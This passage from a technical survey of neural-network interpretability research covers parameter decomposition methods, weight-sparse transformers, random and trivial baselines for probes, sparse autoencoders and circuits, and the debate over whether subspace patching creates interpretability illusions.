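Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine individually harmless noise from many unused parts, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a strict version of the test can reject a decomposition that seems correct. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform.

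VPD makes two other changes. It adds a remainder term that holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the parts always add up exactly to the original weights. It also adds a penalty that discourages subcomponents from being important on many inputs. Without this penalty, a single rank-one matrix could do two unrelated jobs, one when the input points along its reading direction and another when the input points the opposite way.

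### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents but left out the embedding and unembedding. Only about 10,000 subcomponents were ever important, and each token position used an average of 205, or about 2% of those 10,000.

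The table shows the loss on new text when different subcomponents are kept. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

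The subcomponents that VPD marks as important therefore reproduce a noticeably weaker model. For comparison, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave performance corresponding to 10% of GPT-4's training. VPD replaced all the layers at once, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

Adversarial masks did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the masked and original output probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps by the adversary, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. An adversary can still destroy the model's predictions by masking a careful selection of the subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant.

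The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less with all three ways of counting the parts. But the researchers had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, although VPD was less sensitive to the training objective.

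The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. Repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available left the number in use, the sparsity and the reconstruction quality about the same. Larger transcoders, by contrast, used more latents, and a separate geometric check confirmed that many of the additional ones were splits of existing latents.

To measure readability, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick out the intruder. VPD did about as well as standard transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

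### Attention spread over several heads

Circuit studies usually treat each attention head as a unit, but a subcomponent can cover all the heads in a layer. To see how subcomponents work together, take a head's attention score, the product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j, and ignore a correction for the distance between the tokens. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents turns the score into a sum over pairs:

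score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) (u_c · u_c′) (v_c′ · x_j)

Here c indexes the query subcomponents and c′ the key subcomponents, and u_c and u_c′ include only the entries for the head being analysed. Researchers can therefore remove one pair of query and key subcomponents and see which part of the attention pattern disappears.

In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent was important on 97% of tokens and one key subcomponent on nearly all of them. Together they made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. One head in the layer looked like a typical "previous token head", but studying only that head would have missed part of the mechanism.

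Other mechanisms were concentrated in fewer attention heads. One query subcomponent mattered mainly on verbs such as "is" after "it" or "there", and most of its weight was in a single head, with some in a second. It did not track this grammatical relation precisely, however, because a verb late in a text could attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also looks for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial masks found six subcomponents for this prediction, while a search with them kept 150. The table shows the probability of "her" when the other subcomponents are masked in three different ways.

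| Masks on the other subcomponents | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. Together, the six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they omit the parts that suppress competing predictions, which helps explain why they favour "her" more strongly than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most published circuit searches probably have the same flaw, because they don't test masks adversarially. The larger set is also incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

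### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a subcomponent that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

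They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the same matrix. LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text, even with ten training examples. On text from the rest of the dataset, the hand edit had fewer side effects than LoRA with ten examples but more than LoRA with 947. Hand editing might therefore be most useful when training examples are scarce. Other edits may be harder, because the researchers picked emoticons as a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

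The method also leaves much of the computation unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs for individual prompts that show how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. Their procedure for grouping subcomponents compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction heads, whose parts act at different positions. They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

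### Tying weight components to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix in each of three pretrained models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. It worked poorly on the two larger models. They suggest that VPD's training signal is too indirect, because part of it comes from the model's final output and has to pass back through many layers.

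Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), instead trains on the output of the matrix itself. For an input x, the matrix gives y = Wx, and ASPD approximates this as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

An encoder like that of an SAE produces latents from the model's hidden state. Each latent helps to reconstruct the hidden state and sets g_c to 1 or 0, which switches the matching weight component on or off. Training jointly minimises the errors in ŷ and the reconstructed hidden state, so every weight component is tied to an activation feature.

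Cao and colleagues also tested a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their approach. The table shows how often a language model found the intruder among five passages, where chance is 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

ASPD's components were also better for editing. To change one activation feature in Qwen-3-8B, the researchers deleted the weight components with the strongest estimated effect on it. They then measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. For ASPD, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they deleted random components, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

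However, ASPD drops the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that the output be preserved under any combination of ablations. Cao and colleagues tried adding both and found mixed or harmful effects on their measures. But these measures assess how readable and easy to edit the components are, while the two requirements are meant to ensure that the components reflect how the network works. ASPD is therefore closer to the activation-based methods that parameter decomposition was meant to replace.

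The results for Qwen-3-8B cover a single matrix. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices and found weight components for most steps of the indirect object circuit. Removing one query component and one key component from an S-inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Some components were less specific than the known circuit, such as one that responded to a token after any name, not just after "John".

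### Training networks to have readable weights

All these methods are meant to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix, gradually lowering the number kept until about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in their sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so the network cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

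To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below 0.15 while holding everything outside it at its average value. They counted each nonzero weight in the circuit as one connection. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on general code.

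In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
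2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening quote. The head copies the second neuron's signal, whose sign determines which quote the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope researchers could find a circuit this isolated without starting from a task. Other circuits were less isolated. The channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 connections, and those in a bracket-counting circuit have 283.

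Deleting a circuit made the sparse model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But the search did not use adversarial masks, so the circuits may leave out parts that matter, as the six-part explanation of "her" did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing parts at their average value is an imperfect test.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

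They therefore also tried to explain a finished dense model by training a sparse model to match it, together with "bridges" that translate each model's hidden states into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quote to that for a single quote, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

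### Describing single weights

The quote-closing circuit explains what a few weights do in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. They defined recovery as

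recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.001, the recovery is 0.90. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.0085, the recovery there, called the inverse, is 0.15. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules so broad that they would recover almost any effect.

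The researchers then tested each rule on text they had not used to choose it. The last column of the table counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
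| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed.

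Such a rule predicts where a weight matters but does not explain what the weight contributes there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew the new samples from the same source as the original text, so their results do not show whether the descriptions would hold on other kinds of input.

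## Comparing found structure with random and trivial baselines

Testing on new text, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did, exposes rules that fit one sample by luck, but not patterns that the method would find in any network, even an untrained one. To detect those patterns, researchers run the same analysis where the structure cannot exist and compare the scores. If the scores are equally good, the original score is not evidence of learning.

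### The logic of a null test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its parameters with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the hidden states correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive. Anyone who tests 200 unrelated quantities at that level should expect about ten to pass by chance. Standard corrections for multiple tests remove this error.

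They do not help when the effect is real but has nothing to do with training. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a probe on its hidden states can do much better than guessing. The paper therefore proposes applying the method to B randomised networks as well, and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

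If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach the 5% level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's identity often indicates its part of speech and random layers preserve that identity.

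What a random baseline measures also depends on which parameters the researcher randomises. In one test, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the randomised copies of the model kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the final random layer, while the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. The later layers therefore contributed, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

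Comparing found structure with a random baseline is an older idea than work on language models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a classifier's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the classifier's parameters. Biderman and colleagues treat this result and later ones on SAEs as examples of the same problem, which is that some structure comes from the input and some from the person looking for it.

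*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers added case by case. This is its response to the objection that better methods will fix the failures without new statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

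### Control tasks for probes

Testing a probe on a randomised network shows how much it can read without any training of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the probe a second task with meaningless labels to measure how much it could learn by itself.

Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. "Run", for example, is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but in the control task it might always be a preposition. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. They defined

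selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task and can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3). Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

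Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity also separates the second layer from an untrained network, where the probe was almost as accurate (96.3) but much less selective (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information ELMo has drawn from context.

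The method assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. The probe ranked worst of those compared on this gap, called selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A high control score may partly reflect how easily each word's identity can be recovered from the model's representations.

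A control task also tests only for shortcuts that the researcher anticipates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, with an average gap in AUC-ROC of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

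### SAEs on untrained transformers

An SAE has no labels to memorise, but it can still find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

- **Fully randomised.** Random numbers replace all the parameters, with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix.
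- **Randomised except for the embeddings.** The trained embedding and unembedding stay in place.
- **Untrained.** The model has the parameters it started training with.
- **Noise control.** The model is the trained one, but every token gets a fresh random vector each time it occurs, so a word never looks the same twice.

A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score each description, a model was given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. Reconstruction measures were often similar for the trained and randomised versions.

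This may be partly because random layers preserve sparse structure. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same strengths along new directions. If a direction in the input stands for the word "bank", some direction in the output will too, and an SAE can find it. In toy experiments, random MLPs also made unstructured data look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more.

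Latents in the trained and randomised models differed in the range of tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t, where p_t is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it generally stayed lower, and most latents responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent reflects learning, because the noise control had high entropy too. A high-entropy latent is more likely to reflect learning if it also has a description that predicts where it will be active.

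Earlier comparisons were more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that the gap in their results was also wider for small models. They add that many concepts in language are rare, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be, so random layers may preserve more readable structure in text. They claim that average description scores fail to show that SAEs find anything extra in trained transformers, but they do not rule out that SAEs do.

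### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their test with 3,200 known directions had already shown that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still miss most of the directions. Three of the four SAE designs found fewer than a tenth of them, and the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, found 43%.

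When the researchers made all the directions equally common, instead of mixing common and rare ones, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions during training.

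Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that rebuild the hidden state stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide when each latent is active stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

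The researchers scored the SAEs on four measures. The first was explained variance, and the second was how well a language model's description of a latent predicted its activity. The third, probing, measured how well a classifier could predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. The fourth was editing, in which the researchers replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but doesn't change other facts, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

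The paper's headline comparison puts the restricted SAEs at 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for ordinary ones. But these scores do not all belong to the same restricted SAE, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
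| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest at probing and the soft-frozen decoder at editing, but each is much worse at the other task. Across three layers in two language models, with three seeds each, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

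Some of the ties also reflect the test more than the SAEs. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, so it averages 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 at editing and the restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so none of them did much better than leaving the model unchanged.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline overall, but how much it shows depends on how random its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions lies within the allowed angle of a given feature. However, a direction can be useful without reaching a feature. A vector that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction. Raising the minimum to 0.95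 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, yet when they did this, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores therefore do not depend much on whether the directions can move towards real features.

SAEs could also represent a concept through a group of latents, in which case testing single latents would underestimate them. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents are meaningful only in groups would not support that use. They also repeated the probing test with five latents per concept, and the best restricted SAEs scored 3% to 8% lower than the trained ones. The gap was small, but on layer 12 it was wider than with one latent, so testing latents in groups may reveal some of what training adds.

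TopK's success with known directions also counts in favour of SAEs, and it did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. On Gemma-2-2B, however, restricted versions of TopK were competitive with the trained version, as they were for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

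### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than the older ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up the hidden states, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

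Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

p_i = (1/95) Σ_k 1[max_j cos(e_i, e_j^(k)) ≥ 0.7]

Here e_i is the feature's direction, and e_j^(k) is direction j in SAE k. The average was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, though the model was smaller and there were far fewer latents. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

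Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because stable features were active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Unstable features more often tracked surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

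Features that fail to reappear in another SAE, called unstable features, are not necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature counts as reappearing, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs likewise span much the same subspace. That subspace takes up much of the whole space, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

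New SAEs built from the features that reappeared most often explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, so choosing stable features seems to lose little of it. But stability does not prove that a feature reflects learning, because a pattern in the text itself could reappear with every seed.

### Testing circuits against random ones

Circuits need baselines too, because a large enough piece of a network may do well at a task whichever parts it contains. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

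- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit. They allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence.** After they remove the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model. If the remainder still tends to do better on the same prompts, the circuit has left something out.
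- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and measure what happens when they remove an edge from those.

They first checked the tests on networks whose circuits they already knew. They made these networks with Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues that translates a short program directly into the parameters of a transformer. They used two programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the share of tokens that are the letter x. They then tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, including one that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

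| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Apart from the Tracr circuits, the only two circuits that passed any test come from very small transformers, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit performs much worse than the model, because the test counts how often the model outscores the circuit, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 lower than the model would fail. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without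 making either less faithful.

Both circuits did pass an easier test, reproducing the model's scores significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so their faithfulness is not due to chance.

A pass on the equivalence and independence tests can also be misleading, because a circuit passes when the data do not show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. Removing a circuit is also an unreliable test. Replacing the activations of the indirect object or greater-than circuit with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than doing the same to the entire model, but this did not happen when the activations were set to zero instead.

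Researchers can check an explanation against the right answer only in networks with a known mechanism, but these networks are much tidier than trained ones. TopK recovered nearly every direction when all were equally common, but fewer than half when some were more common than others. On a real model, it had no clear advantage over its own restricted versions.

### Which check rules out which error

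These checks are not interchangeable, because each varies a different part of the analysis.

| Check | Error it can rule out | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorised the labels | The model never uses the property |
| Randomised network | The pattern comes from the input or the architecture | Training produced the pattern, but it has no effect on the output |
| Frozen SAE | A large set of random latents would score as well | The SAE still overlooks rare features |
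| New seeds | The feature depends on the SAE's random start | The same artefact appears with every seed |
| Random circuits | Any circuit of that size would do as well | The circuit is incomplete or contains parts it does not need |
| Known mechanism | The method fails even on simple networks with a known answer | The method fails on networks that training has made more complicated |

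## When interventions mislead and several explanations fit

A structure may play no part in how a network normally works, even if it beats random baselines and changing it changes the output as predicted. Sometimes the intervention activates a pathway to the output that the network does not otherwise use. In other cases, several incompatible explanations pass the same causal test.

### A direction that works only when patched

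Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches only the part of a hidden state that lies along learned directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along such a direction can change the output as if the direction carried a feature, even when the network does not use the direction that way. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion.

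Suppose a layer's hidden state has two entries, and later layers ignore the first and multiply the second by 4. The hidden state is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first entry differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output, so it is "disconnected". The second could affect the output but is 0 on both prompts, so it is "dormant". The layer therefore contributes nothing to the output on either prompt.

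Now patch from A into B along the unit vector v = (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two entries equally:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The two hidden states are 1.41 apart along v, so the patch adds (1, 1) to h_B, which gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the layer contributes 4 to the output.

| Patch from A into B | Hidden state | Contribution to the output |
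|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both entries | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 4 |

The disconnected entry supplies the difference between the prompts, and the dormant entry supplies the effect. A search that rewards only the effect on the output can easily find this combination. MLP layers have many disconnected dimensions that such a search can use. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the neuron space's dimensions are disconnected.

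### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the indirect object task. The signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in that layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

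| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole hidden state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its "disconnected" part is removed. That part is only approximately disconnected, because the three main name movers do not read it but other heads might.

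Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that training stored name order in the layer.

They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. They showed that these patches are closely related to small edits of the layer's output weights. This relationship may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

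### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that patches can behave this way but reject the word "illusion". Hidden states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction for a feature may have a large disconnected part.

Their main example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The second entry is always 0, so the signal passes through the third. But patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 5. Patching the third entry gives the same output.

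Wu and colleagues apply the test for an illusion to the third entry. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector unscaled. The patching formula requires stretching it to length 1, which gives the full output of 5. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) then passes the test too, because what remains of it points the same way, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would make the two directions swap roles, so calling one of them faithful is artificial here. They argue that real models are different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as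 an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. They add that the share of the logit difference removed can be misleading, since a patch that lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components often share a signal, so patching one of them matters if it consistently removes half of the model's preference. The model's usual preference is also far stronger than in that example.

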